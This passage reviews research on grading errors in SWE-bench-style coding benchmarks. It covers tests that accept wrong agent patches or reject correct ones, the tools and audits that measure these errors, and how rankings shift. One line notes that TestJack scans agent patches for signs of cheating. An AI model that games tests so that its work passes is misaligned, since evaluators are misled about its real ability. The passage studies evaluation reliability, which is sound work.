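
In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used a language model to add tests, but the model wrote them without seeing the agents' patches. GPT-4o read the issue and the original tests, chose where to add new tests in the test files, and generated 61 sets of tests per task. If the reference patch and an agent's patch gave different results on these tests, two of the researchers reviewed the case.

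For example, to resolve one issue in seaborn, another plotting library, agents had to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in `x` and `y`. In the original test, both lists had missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only `x` had a missing value.

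Yu, Zhu and colleagues found weak tests in 36 tasks across Verified and SWE-bench Lite, 26 of them in Verified. Of the 584 accepted agent patches for those 26 tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests. This percentage covers only tasks already known to have weak tests, so it is not comparable with the 11%.

The full count of 345 wrong patches also includes some that were accepted because of a different kind of grading error. SWE-bench searches the printed log for patterns to identify which tests passed, and it misread some test names when an entry ran over two lines. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches on Verified, nearly as many as the new tests did.

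### Generating wrong patches to find gaps in the tests

SWE-ABS, a tool by Yu, Cao and colleagues, searches for gaps more systematically, in two stages. The first stage looks for code that the tests do not run. GPT-5 uses the issue, the reference patch and the original tests to write additional tests. It then reviews them and loosens any that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, SWE-ABS identifies the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed code or depend on it. A coverage tool shows which of these lines the tests still miss, and GPT-5 writes tests to run them.

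The second stage looks for behaviour that the tests run but do not check. For each task, GPT-5 writes up to two mutants, which are deliberately wrong versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests. One task was to make astropy, an astronomy library, accept commands in a certain file format in upper or lower case. The reference patch recognises "NO" in any mixture of cases. The mutant recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the original tests did not detect the error.

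Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong mutant passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a test that the mutant fails. If a mutant behaves the same as the reference patch but fails the tests, they are too strict and GPT-5 loosens them.

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from the top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed. These failures were spread across 251 of the 500 tasks. The average score fell by 14.56 points. The first-ranked entry fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place, and the new best score was 65.40%.

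Most of this effect came from having a model write more tests. The initial tests alone lowered the average score by 10.34 points. Adding tests for lines that had not been run increased the drop to 11.30 points, and adding the tests based on mutants increased it to 14.56. This suggests that most of the gaps are in what the tests check rather than in which lines they run.

Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. One of the logic errors was in a patch for Django, which was supposed to show the "Save as new" button to users with permission to add records, rather than to those with permission to change them. The agent's patch required both permissions, and the original tests didn't include a user with only permission to add records.

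Adding tests can also cause false rejections. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 sets still required incidental details of the reference patch. One task was to fix a crash in the testing tool pytest that occurred when it displayed certain values. The reference patch also happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test then required at most 42 characters.

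They corrected these 53 sets by hand before computing the main results. Without those tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, so nearly a quarter of the 2,184 rejections depend on the manual corrections. They inspected the tests rather than every rejected patch, so some of the remaining rejected patches may be correct. The 19.78% is therefore the share of patches that fail the stricter tests, and the share that is actually wrong may be lower.

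Pro's tests had similar gaps. In a sample of 150 tasks that at least one agent had passed, SWE-ABS found weak tests in 97, and the average score fell by 16.46 points.

### Finding counterexamples from the task description

Yao and colleagues designed their tool, TestJack, to judge patches by what the task asks for rather than by how the reference patch behaves. It examines each accepted patch and looks for a test that shows it to be wrong. Let $Q$ be the set of requirements that the task description states or implies, $g$ the reference patch and $p$ the agent's patch. A test $t$, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure as before, is a valid counterexample if

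$$t \text{ checks some } q \in Q, \qquad t(g)=1, \qquad t(p)=0 .$$

The condition on $Q$ is meant to exclude tests for incidental details of the reference patch, such as the limit of 42 characters. The reference patch is required to pass because a model may misunderstand the task and write a test with the wrong expected result.

An agent running GPT-5.5 breaks the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover. It looks in the patch for code that no test runs, signs of cheating and ordinary mistakes, then writes a test for each suspected fault and runs it with both patches. A second agent checks each test against the task description alone, without using the reference patch to infer requirements. TestJack rejects the patch if it fails any valid test.

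Implied requirements are the hardest to judge. If more than half of the models with accepted patches on a task fail to meet an implied requirement, TestJack treats the task description as ambiguous and does not reject patches for missing that requirement.

One such task adds a flag called `is_following_end` to a scrolling text display. The description does not define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. In that case, all 30 accepted patches set it to true if the display is at the end, but the reference patch sets it to false. TestJack did not count these patches as wrong because they agreed with each other. Real mistakes can also go uncounted under this rule, because models may all miss the same clear requirement.

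Yao and colleagues applied TestJack to Verified, the public set of Pro, and three benchmarks whose developers had tried to avoid weak tests. The largest of these three, DeepSWE, has 113 tasks across 91 repositories and five programming languages. Its developers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch instead of taking them from pull requests, and intended the tests to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour. The other two, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, contributed only 13 and 2 tasks.

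For Verified and Pro, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on each task in mini-SWE-agent. For the others, they used published attempts by several models.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted by the official tests | Rejected by TestJack | Share of accepted patches rejected | Resolved rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| Pro, public set | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
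| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 8,862 | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall rate of 34.4% mainly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the rejected patches. Without it, the rate would be 18.6%.

Yao and colleagues conclude from the high rates on DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon that careful test design does not remove the problem. But these rates do not show that DeepSWE's tests are weaker than Verified's, because the share of accepted patches that are wrong depends on how many wrong patches the agents submit as well as on the tests. Agents submit more wrong patches and fewer correct ones on a hard benchmark, so wrong patches would make up a larger share of those accepted even if the tests were equally good.

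The share of wrong patches that the tests accept is a better measure of the tests themselves. On Verified, the official tests rejected 195 patches and accepted 61 that TestJack rejected. If all 256 were wrong, the tests accepted 24% of the wrong patches. The same calculation gives 24% for Pro and 27% for DeepSWE. By this measure, the three benchmarks' tests are about equally good at catching wrong patches, and the much higher rejection rates on Pro and DeepSWE are mostly due to harder tasks.

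These shares are rough. Some of the patches that the official tests rejected were probably correct, which would make the true shares higher. TestJack can also miss a mistake, particularly if the reference patch makes the same one, because no test can then satisfy its rule.

### Why the estimates for Verified differ

Estimates vary widely between studies, even for the same benchmark. The table shows the share of accepted Verified patches that each method found to be wrong. For the generated tests, the share includes every patch they rejected, even if it was not shown to be wrong.

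| Method | Accepted patches | Agents | Share wrong or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual inspection (Aleithan and colleagues) | 112 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 22% |
| PatchDiff and manual review (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | three agents | about 11% |
| UTBoost tests, rerun by Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 | top 30 entries in 2025 | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS (Yu, Cao and colleagues) | 11,041 | top 30 entries in 2025 | 19.8% |
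| TestJack (Yao and colleagues) | 805 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6% |

The testing method alone can greatly change the rejection rate. UTBoost and SWE-ABS tested the same patches, but SWE-ABS rejected about twenty times as many. A low rejection rate may therefore mean only that the added tests were not very thorough.

SWE-ABS and TestJack examined patches from different agents, which could explain part of the gap between 19.8% and 7.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the models behind the 30 leaderboard entries and may make fewer mistakes that the tests miss. But a newer model is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the rejection rate seems to fall slowly as models improve. Yu, Cao and colleagues' scores before and after adding their tests imply that SWE-ABS rejected between 14 and 26% of each entry's accepted patches. In a separate comparison of models in mini-SWE-agent, it rejected 28% of GPT-4o's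 accepted patches and 22% of those by the far stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

The source of the tests probably matters too. SWE-ABS starts from the reference patch and treats its behaviour as correct. Although it tries to remove tests for incidental details, it can still reject a patch over something the issue doesn't require. TestJack starts from the issue and discards such tests. In the Django task, mishandling a numeric password would count against a patch under SWE-ABS, but under TestJack only if the reviewing agent agreed that the issue implied this case and most models had handled it. Issues in Verified are often short, so the two approaches can easily produce different requirements for the same issue.

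Nobody has run both tools on the same Verified patches, which would separate these explanations. Yao and colleagues did compare them on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, using the same model to write the tests. SWE-ABS rejected 248 of the 2,931 accepted patches, or 8.5%. TestJack's full search rejected 1,265, or 43%, and SWE-ABS rejected 9.9% of those. A reduced version of TestJack, which searches a few patches per task and reuses the tests it finds on the others, rejected 72.4% of them.

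SWE-ABS is thus the stricter tool on Verified but much the more lenient one on these benchmarks. One likely reason is that it writes its tests before it sees any agent's patch. This may work well for the small fixes in Verified, where the original tests have obvious gaps. The tasks in DeepSWE are larger and already have tests written specifically for them, so the mistakes those tests miss may depend more on how each agent built its solution.

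However, the comparison favours TestJack because Yao and colleagues treated the results of its full search as correct. Any real mistake that SWE-ABS found and the full search missed counted against SWE-ABS. The full search confirmed only about half of the rejections by either SWE-ABS or the cheaper version of TestJack. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two versions of TestJack mainly to ambiguous task descriptions, which they found in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks.

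## How often do tests reject a correct patch?

The person who wrote a task's issue could usually describe the symptom but not the solution, while the contributor who wrote the tests already had a fix. That contributor chose function names, error messages and return values while writing the fix, and the tests may check them even though the issue doesn't specify them. A patch that resolves the issue with different choices can then fail the tests.

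The filter that turns pull requests into tasks runs the tests on only one correct patch, the reference patch, so it does not catch tests that reject other correct patches.

Datasets for training agents have the same gap, because researchers build them the same way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, had a language model examine 17,861 training tasks that had passed such a filter. It found 1,233 tasks (6.9%) whose tests check behaviour the issue never mentions. In another 4,028 (22.6%), the tests were too restrictive or checked something other than what the issue asked for. An agent training on such a task can write a correct fix and get no reward.

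False rejections are harder to prove than false acceptances. One wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is weak. But as Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, a failure alone doesn't prove a false rejection, because the patch may be wrong. Someone has to compare the patch with a description written in ordinary prose and judge whether it does what the description asks.

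### Correct fixes that fail

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which declare what type a value should have. For a parameter declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The pull request added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and one of its test files imports that function by name.

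The issue doesn't mention this name. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with another name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in that file. The patch fails even if its diagrams are exactly what the user wanted. OpenAI uses this task, pylint-4551, as its example of a test that is too narrow.

Its example of a test that is too wide is sympy-18199. Sympy's function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers $x$ that satisfy $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$. If $p$ divides $a$, then $x=0$ is a solution, but the function left it out. For instance, the result of `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0. The pull request fixed this fault and two others, and also made the function work for composite $p$. The task description contains only the issue about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed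 the tests for the other two.

In django-16667, the tests run the right code but accept only one answer. Django's `SelectDateWidget`, a form field for entering dates, crashed if a request contained a very large year, month or day. A patch only has to stop the crash to resolve the issue, but the test requires the widget to return the string `0-0-0`. A patch that returns the submitted values, as Aggarwal and Hu note the widget already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

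Tests can also reject a correct patch because they require exact wording. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django task to phase out the template filter `length_is` in favour of `length`. The test checks the full text of the deprecation warning, which the issue does not give. A fix that raises the right kind of warning in different words fails, so the human annotators judged the tests inadequate.

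Whether to blame the test or the description is partly a matter of taste. The sympy task would be fair if its description included all three issues, and the pylint task if its description gave the function's name. OpenAI called tests like those for sympy "wide tests" in its first audit, then classed the same fault as an "underspecified prompt" in its second.

### OpenAI's audit of tasks that o3 often failed

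OpenAI had already screened Verified for overly specific tests in 2024. By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

It ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one independently, and a further team checked every fault that any of them reported. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

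| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check functions the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, and it chose tasks that a strong model often failed. Faulty tests are one cause of such failures, so they are probably more common in these tasks than in the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, but the audit did not cover the other 362, some of which may also have faulty tests that o3 happened to pass.

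The figure also does not give the share of correct patches that the tests reject. A test can reject some correct patches even when most agents write one that it accepts. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes this distinction for the 53 tasks in which SWE-ABS had generated overly strict tests.

Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in September 2026, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. OpenAI had therefore overstated the faults, at least for models, when it said they made tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. A model can pass such a task by guessing the missing detail, inferring it from the repository, or remembering the human fix, which OpenAI suspected in some cases.

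### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026 OpenAI published a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews.

In the first review, AI agents investigated each task with access to its repository. They could run the tests and read nearby code, which helped them distinguish real gaps in the description from gaps a developer could fill by following the project's conventions. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the public set.

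In the second review, five trained engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the description, tests and reference patch before seeing the automated analysis, and referred disagreements for further review. They judged 249 tasks, or 34.1%, to be broken. OpenAI summarised the two reviews as finding about 30% of tasks broken.

These percentages are out of all 731 tasks, so they are easier to interpret than the 59.4% for Verified. They may be too low, however, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

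The audit sorted the faults into four types:

- overly strict tests, which require details that the description does not give;
- underspecified prompts, which leave out requirements that the tests check and that a developer could not reasonably infer;
- low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature;
- misleading prompts, which point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

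Low-coverage tests let incorrect patches pass, so the 30% does not estimate how many tasks reject correct ones. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review for 4.1%. Without these tasks, the two totals fall to 24.7% and 23.3%. Much of the disagreement between the reviews was therefore about low coverage, and they nearly agree on how many tasks have mainly the other three faults.

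How auditors choose tasks can affect which fault appears most common. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks in which the most common problem was overly lenient tests. A search that starts from failures tends to find overly strict tests, but a random sample also includes many tasks that models pass, where a lenient test can accept an incorrect patch.

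### Asking two models whether every correct fix would pass

Expert review is expensive, and neither OpenAI audit reports how often its reviewers were wrong. Aggarwal and Hu tried to detect overspecified tests automatically and to measure the error rate. They asked whether every correct fix would pass the evaluation tests if it came from a competent developer who knew the repository and the description but had seen neither the tests nor the reference patch. The answer is a score from 1 to 4:

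| Score | What the evaluation tests check |
|---|---|
| 1 | What the description states, or its own example, almost word for word |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error or closely related inputs |
| 3 | Visible behaviour, but only one of several valid choices, such as an exact message or order |
| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix, such as a private function, an internal value or a name the description never mentions |

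At 1 and 2, every reasonable correct fix passes. At 3 and 4, at least one reasonable correct fix fails.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separately scored each task from its description and tests, without seeing the repository or the reference patch. Each model listed the tests' requirements and decided whether the description or an obvious convention settled each one. For any requirement left open, the model tried to describe a reasonable fix that would violate it. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task as overspecified only if both models gave it at least a 3.

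Measuring the error rate required tasks already known to be overspecified or sound. The overspecified set had 112 tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified because all three annotators thought the tests might reject valid solutions, and 75 from Pro whose overly narrow tests other researchers had since repaired. The sound set had 157 tasks from Verified. The annotators had found no problem with their tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 leaderboard submissions had solved each task, with patches that differed from one another.

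They wrote the prompt using 40% of these tasks and tested it on the rest. Together, the two models flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks in the test set (89%) and 4 of the 94 sound ones (4%). Claude alone had the same rates, so adding GPT made little difference. GPT alone flagged 94% of the overspecified tasks but also 18% of the sound ones.

The four false flags may not be errors. In each case, both models identified a specific choice that the description leaves open, such as the order of a list or the exact text of an error message. Nearly all agents happened to make the choice the test requires.

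Across the full benchmarks, the models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in Pro (35%). If the error rates from the validation held for every task in Verified, the corrected share would be

$$\frac{0.234-0.043}{0.893-0.043} \approx 0.22 ,$$

so these errors would barely change the result. But the validation tasks were clear cases, on which annotators or agents had largely agreed. The two models agreed less often on the full benchmarks, and their scores differed by two or more points on about a tenth of the tasks. The accuracy on such borderline tasks is unknown.

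The figure for Pro is less certain, because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks they knew were sound. They also found only 78% of the known overspecified Pro tasks in the test set, compared with 97% of the overspecified tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified. The high rate for Pro is surprising because its descriptions are more detailed than those in Verified, but the added detail evidently does not cover everything the tests check.

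Flagged tasks have much lower success rates. On average, 31% of the top 30 submissions to Verified solved a flagged task, compared with 88% for the others. Part of this gap could arise because harder tasks tend to have more complicated tests, but it remains among tasks of similar estimated difficulty:

| Estimated time to fix | Flagged | Success rate, flagged | Success rate, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
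| Under 15 minutes | 26 of 194 (13%) | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 65 of 261 (25%) | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 26 of 45 (58%) | 16% | 68% |

More than half of the 45 hardest tasks are flagged. A low score on these tasks may therefore partly reflect strict tests, even though the tasks look like the best measure of how well an agent handles difficult work.

### Regrading failed patches with looser tests

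A lower success rate does not show that the failing patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and regraded patches that agents had already submitted. They collected 2,186 patches for 108 flagged tasks from the top 30 submissions. Each patch had failed at least one evaluation test but no regression test.

Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests for each task. It received the description, the tests, the reference patch and the two models' explanations of what was too strict. It could loosen only requirements that the description left open, and it could decline if it judged the tests fair. After the edits, at least one evaluation test still had to fail on the original code, and the reference patch and all ag
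patches that had passed the old tests had to pass the new ones.

A looser test will accept more patches whether or not the original was too strict, so the researchers repeated the procedure on 79 control tasks that neither model had flagged. Claude had to loosen the test in one version and could decline in another. They also ran the second version on the flagged tasks, without giving Claude the explanations.

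| | Flagged, with explanations | Flagged, without explanations | Control, forced to loosen | Control, free to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 | 108 | 79 | 79 |
| Failed patches | 2,186 | 2,186 | 417 | 417 |
| Tasks with valid looser tests | 93 | 82 | 76 | 0 |
| Failed patches that then passed | 61% | 49% | 29% | 0% |

The contrast between 49% and 0% is weaker evidence than it seems, because Claude was also one of the two models that had flagged the tasks, so its decision not to change the control tests partly repeats its earlier judgment. The forced control is more informative, with a difference of 32 points between 61% and 29% (95% interval 14 to 50).

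Five tasks account for 96 of the 120 control patches that passed. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each. In four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered, so they were wrong but passed the looser tests. Some of the 1,331 patches that passed on flagged tasks may also be wrong, so 61% is an upper bound on the share that were correct.

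In one flagged task, a pylint user asked the developers to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and to follow a standard that puts program data in `~/.local/share`. The reference patch uses the system's cache folder instead, and the test requires that location. None of the top 30 submissions passed. All 30 passed the looser test, including one that used `~/.local/share`. But the looser test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, a temporary location that nothing in the issue supports.

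django-11790 is a clearer case of a test rejecting a correct patch. The task was to make a login form show its maximum length again. The test requires the stored value to be the number 255, but an agent stored the text `'255'`, as Django does elsewhere, and produced the same web page as the reference patch. With a test that checks the page itself, 22 of the 23 regraded patches passed.

If all 1,331 patches were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would resolve 33 to 60 more tasks, a gain of 6.6 to 12 percentage points. All but two would change rank. The joint leaders would drop to third and fourth place, so strict tests can change how systems rank as well as their scores.

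### Why estimates of faulty tasks range from 4% to 59%

Three other reviews of Verified found fewer faults. Brand and Denain examined by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five top submissions had solved by mid-2025, and judged 14 invalid because the issue was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. If the other 45 were invalid at the same rate, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. Also applying that rate to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%. Brand and Denain therefore put the fault rate between 5 and 10%.

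In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) read all 500 tasks and compared each pull request with its issue, using the developers' discussions as evidence. They found a mismatch in 68 tasks (13.6%). In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect every task for faults in the instructions, environment or tests. Without seeing OpenAI's audit, the agent marked pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 as having major faults, but it marked only 19 other tasks that way.

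| Review | Tasks examined | What counts as a fault | Share of examined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues | all 500 | a major flaw that expertise cannot overcome | 4.2% |
| Wang, Xu and He | all 500 | the pull request does not match its issue | 13.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | all 500 | some reasonable correct fix fails | 23.4% |
| Brand and Denain | 40 that five top submissions failed | unclear issue or overly restrictive tests | 35% |
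| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | serious fault in the tests or description | 59.4% |

The two highest shares come from reviews of tasks that agents had failed. The choice of tasks can change the share greatly even if the reviewers and the criterion stay the same. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% solved. Wang, Xu and He found mismatches in 41.2% of the tasks that no leaderboard agent had solved and in 5.7% of those that more than 100 agents had solved.

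Allowing for this brings two of the estimates close together. If 5% of the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit are also faulty, that adds about 18 tasks to the 82, for a total of about 20% of the benchmark, compared with Aggarwal and Hu's 23%. The 5% comes from a somewhat different group of tasks, so the agreement is only rough.

Brand and Denain's estimate is low partly because they assumed that tasks solved by three or more of the five submissions have no faults. But they also found faults in a smaller share of failed tasks than OpenAI did, 35% against 59.4%. OpenAI had at least six people look for faults in each task, which gave it more chances to notice one.

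Brand and Denain deliberately judged the tasks strictly, so a looser standard does not explain the difference. For example, they counted one task as invalid because its issue mentions only negative hours, while the tests also cover negative minutes. Aggarwal and Hu would probably have called those tests reasonable, since under their definition, a correct fix should handle closely related inputs.

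Different definitions of a fault account for most of the gap between the reviews that covered all 500 tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues asked their agent to imagine five experienced developers with only the task description, and to judge whether most of them could reliably write a solution that passes. A task has a major fault if this is almost impossible. Aggarwal and Hu told their models to flag a task if even one reasonable fix would fail, even if most developers would make the choice that the tests require. So a test for an obvious but unstated error message could count as a fault in the second study but not in the first. Including minor faults, which a developer can overcome with some work, raises the first study's share of faulty tasks to 11.4%.

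Wang, Xu and He used yet another standard, treating an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer had asked for the missing information or the developers had later changed the requirements. They found only one task in which the tests require exact text that the issue does not give. Aggarwal and Hu placed 78 tasks at score 3, a level that covers fixed orders and values as well as exact messages. However, 30 of Wang, Xu and He's 68 mismatches involve a pull request that was itself faulty or incomplete, which does not necessarily make its tests too strict.

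### From faulty tasks to rejected patches

All of these reviews count tasks. For the effect on a score, it is more useful to know what share of correct patches the tests reject, and the regrading experiment allows a rough estimate. The top 30 submissions had 11,162 accepted patches in total. If all of these were correct, and so were the 1,331 that passed the looser tests, the tests rejected

$$\frac{1{,}331}{11{,}162+1{,}331} \approx 0.107 ,$$

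or about 11% of the correct patches. This is far below the 23% of tasks with overspecified tests because agents often make the choice that the tests require. The estimate is too high to the extent that looser tests let wrong patches through. It is too low to the extent that some accepted patches were wrong or that tests on unflagged tasks also rejected correct ones.

Human review gives a lower estimate of how many rejected patches are correct. As a side check in a study of whether maintainers would merge agents' patches, METR asked maintainers to review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found valid patches for only one of the 27 issues, or 3.7%. In the regrading experiment, the 1,331 patches make up about 35% of the 3,838 unsuccessful attempts by the top 30 submissions.

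The METR sample is too small to be conclusive. One success in 27 is compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 18%, and METR did not choose the patches at random. Even 18% is well below 35%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of projects doesn't explain it either. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged 22 of the 95 tasks from these projects, or 23%, the same share as in the whole benchmark.

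A more likely reason is that the maintainers applied a different standard. They decided whether they would merge a patch, so they could reject one that resolves the issue but is badly written or ignores the project's conventions. The looser tests check only behaviour, and sometimes too little of it. METR's patches also came from generally weaker agents, whose failures were more likely to be real mistakes. The share of rejected patches that are correct probably lies between the two figures for the top 30 submissions, but no study has had maintainers review a random sample of those submissions' failures.

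Strict tests can now lower the strongest models' scores on Verified by only a few points. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing 15 tasks, so correcting every false rejection could raise its score by at most 3 points. It must also have passed at least 102 of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. The best reported score on Pro's public set is 80.3%, so false rejections could still be lowering it by up to about 20 points.

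## How do the two kinds of grading error combine, and can the tests be repaired?

Wrong patches that pass raise the resolved rate, and correct patches that fail lower it. Let $p$ be the reported rate, $w$ the share of accepted patches that are wrong, and $r$ the share of rejected patches that are correct. The accepted and correct patches make up $p(1-w)$ of all attempts, and the rejected but correct ones make up $(1-p)r$. The true rate is the sum:

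$$T = p(1-w) + (1-p)r .$$

The two errors cancel if $pw = (1-p)r$. At a reported rate of 80%, four times as many patches pass the tests as fail, so $r$ has to be four times $w$.

Here are two invented agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate, $p$ | 80% | 78% |
| Accepted patches that are wrong, $w$ | 8% | 2% |
| Rejected patches that are correct, $r$ | 40% | 50% |
| Accepted and correct, $p(1-w)$ | 73.6% | 76.4% |
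| Rejected but correct, $(1-p)r$ | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| True rate, $T$ | 81.6% | 87.4% |

The tests misgraded 14.4% of agent A's patches, but its score is only 1.6 points too low because the two kinds of error mostly cancelled out. Agent B's score is 9.4 points too low because the tests rejected many of its correct patches and accepted few wrong ones. A leads by 2 points on the reported rate, but B's true rate is almost 6 points higher than A's. A benchmark can therefore score one agent almost correctly and still rank it wrongly against another.

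### Why error rates do not transfer between agents

Taking $w$ from one study and $r$ from another can give an unreliable estimate of the true rate. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.5% on Verified, and Yao and colleagues judged 7.6% of its accepted patches wrong. If 35% of its rejected patches were correct, which is the upper estimate for the top 30 leaderboard submissions, its true rate would be 81.2%. If $r$ were instead 3.7%, as in METR's small maintainer review, the true rate would be 75.1%. Neither value of $r$ comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's own patches.

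Borrowed values are unreliable because $w$ and $r$ depend on the agent's ability as well as on the tests. Suppose the tests accept a share $a$ of all correct patches and a share $b$ of all wrong ones. Then

$$p = aT + b(1-T), \qquad w = \frac{b(1-T)}{p}, \qquad r = \frac{(1-a)T}{1-p} .$$

Suppose the tests accept 90% of correct patches ($a$) and 25% of wrong ones ($b$) for every agent. An agent that truly resolves 90% of the tasks gets a reported rate of 83.5%. Of its accepted patches, 3% are wrong ($w$), and of its rejected patches, 55% are correct ($r$). An agent that truly resolves 40% gets a reported rate of 51%, with $w$ at 29% and $r$ at 8%. With the same tests, $w$ is lower and $r$ is higher for the stronger agent because it submits fewer wrong patches and more correct ones.

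If $a$ and $b$ were the same for every agent, the reported rate would rise with the true rate, so the ranking would be correct. Only the gaps between agents would shrink, here to 65% of their real size. The ranking of the invented agents reverses mainly because the tests catch 65% of A's wrong patches but 88% of B's. Real rankings can be wrong for the same reason if agents tend to make different kinds of mistakes.

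A better method is to measure both errors on the same attempts. Datacurve, a startup that makes training data for coding models, reports that Pro's tests produced 8% false positives and 25% false negatives in its audit. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives the figures as 8.5% and 24%. It reports that Datacurve drew 30 Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the task.

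VentureBeat also reports that about a third of the verdicts were wrong, which is the sum of the two error rates. The rates can be added only if both are shares of all attempts. If they are, the tests understated the true resolved rate on these attempts by about 15.5 points.

Datacurve published the audit to introduce DeepSWE, its own rival to Pro, and found error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), the write-up of a talk by a Datacurve engineer, notes that the company's later technical report calls the result disagreement between the tests and the judge, which is not the same as a true error rate. The choice of judge matters a great deal. TestJack rejected 1,240 patches that DeepSWE's tests had accepted, or 20% of all the attempts that Yao and colleagues examined. The two audits used different attempts, but that can hardly explain a gap between 0.3% and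 20%.

### How far real rankings move

Yu, Cao and colleagues regraded accepted patches with the stricter SWE-ABS tests, and Aggarwal and Hu regraded failed patches with looser ones. Both used leading submissions to Verified, so for some systems the two corrections can be applied together:

| System | Reported | Lost under stricter tests | Gained under looser tests | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
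| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | −16.6 | +9.0 | 71.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | −12.0 | +8.6 | 74.0% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | −15.6 | +10.8 | 72.0% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | −13.0 | +7.6 | 71.4% |

The system with the highest reported score has the lowest score after both corrections. The corrected scores are still not true rates, because both sets of new tests also misgrade some patches. The gaps between the scores are also small enough for sampling error to matter. But the corrections clearly differ between systems, by up to 4.6 points for the stricter tests and 3.2 points for the looser ones.

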